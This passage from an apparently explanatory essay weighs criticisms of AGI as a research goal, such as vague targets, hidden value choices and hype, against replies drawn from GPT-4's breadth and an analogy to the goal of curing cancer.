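They also object to the goal's effects on research. A vague target encourages bad science, because nobody can say what result would count as failure. It makes choices about values look technical. It can become popular because of money and fashion rather than merit. Promising a system that does everything also lets developers put off deciding what it is for and how to test it. They recommend more specific and varied goals, and giving more disciplines and communities a say in choosing them.

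One reply is that aiming for breadth worked. GPT-4 could draft a contract and explain a proof because OpenAI trained it on many kinds of text. A field that had pursued only specific applications might have produced better translation programs but nothing like GPT-4. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues could answer that breadth is itself a specific property, which researchers can aim for and measure without the term AGI.

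Another reply is that a loose goal can be useful as long as the projects under it are precise. "Curing cancer" covers hundreds of diseases, and no single test would show that somebody had done it. The goal still attracts money and talented people, and a trial of a particular drug for a particular tumour can fail in a way everyone recognizes. The comparison supports using "AGI" as a name for a general direction, but it doesn't support a company's announcement that it has reached AGI, because even a claim to have cured cancer would need to specify which cancers and how many patients survived.
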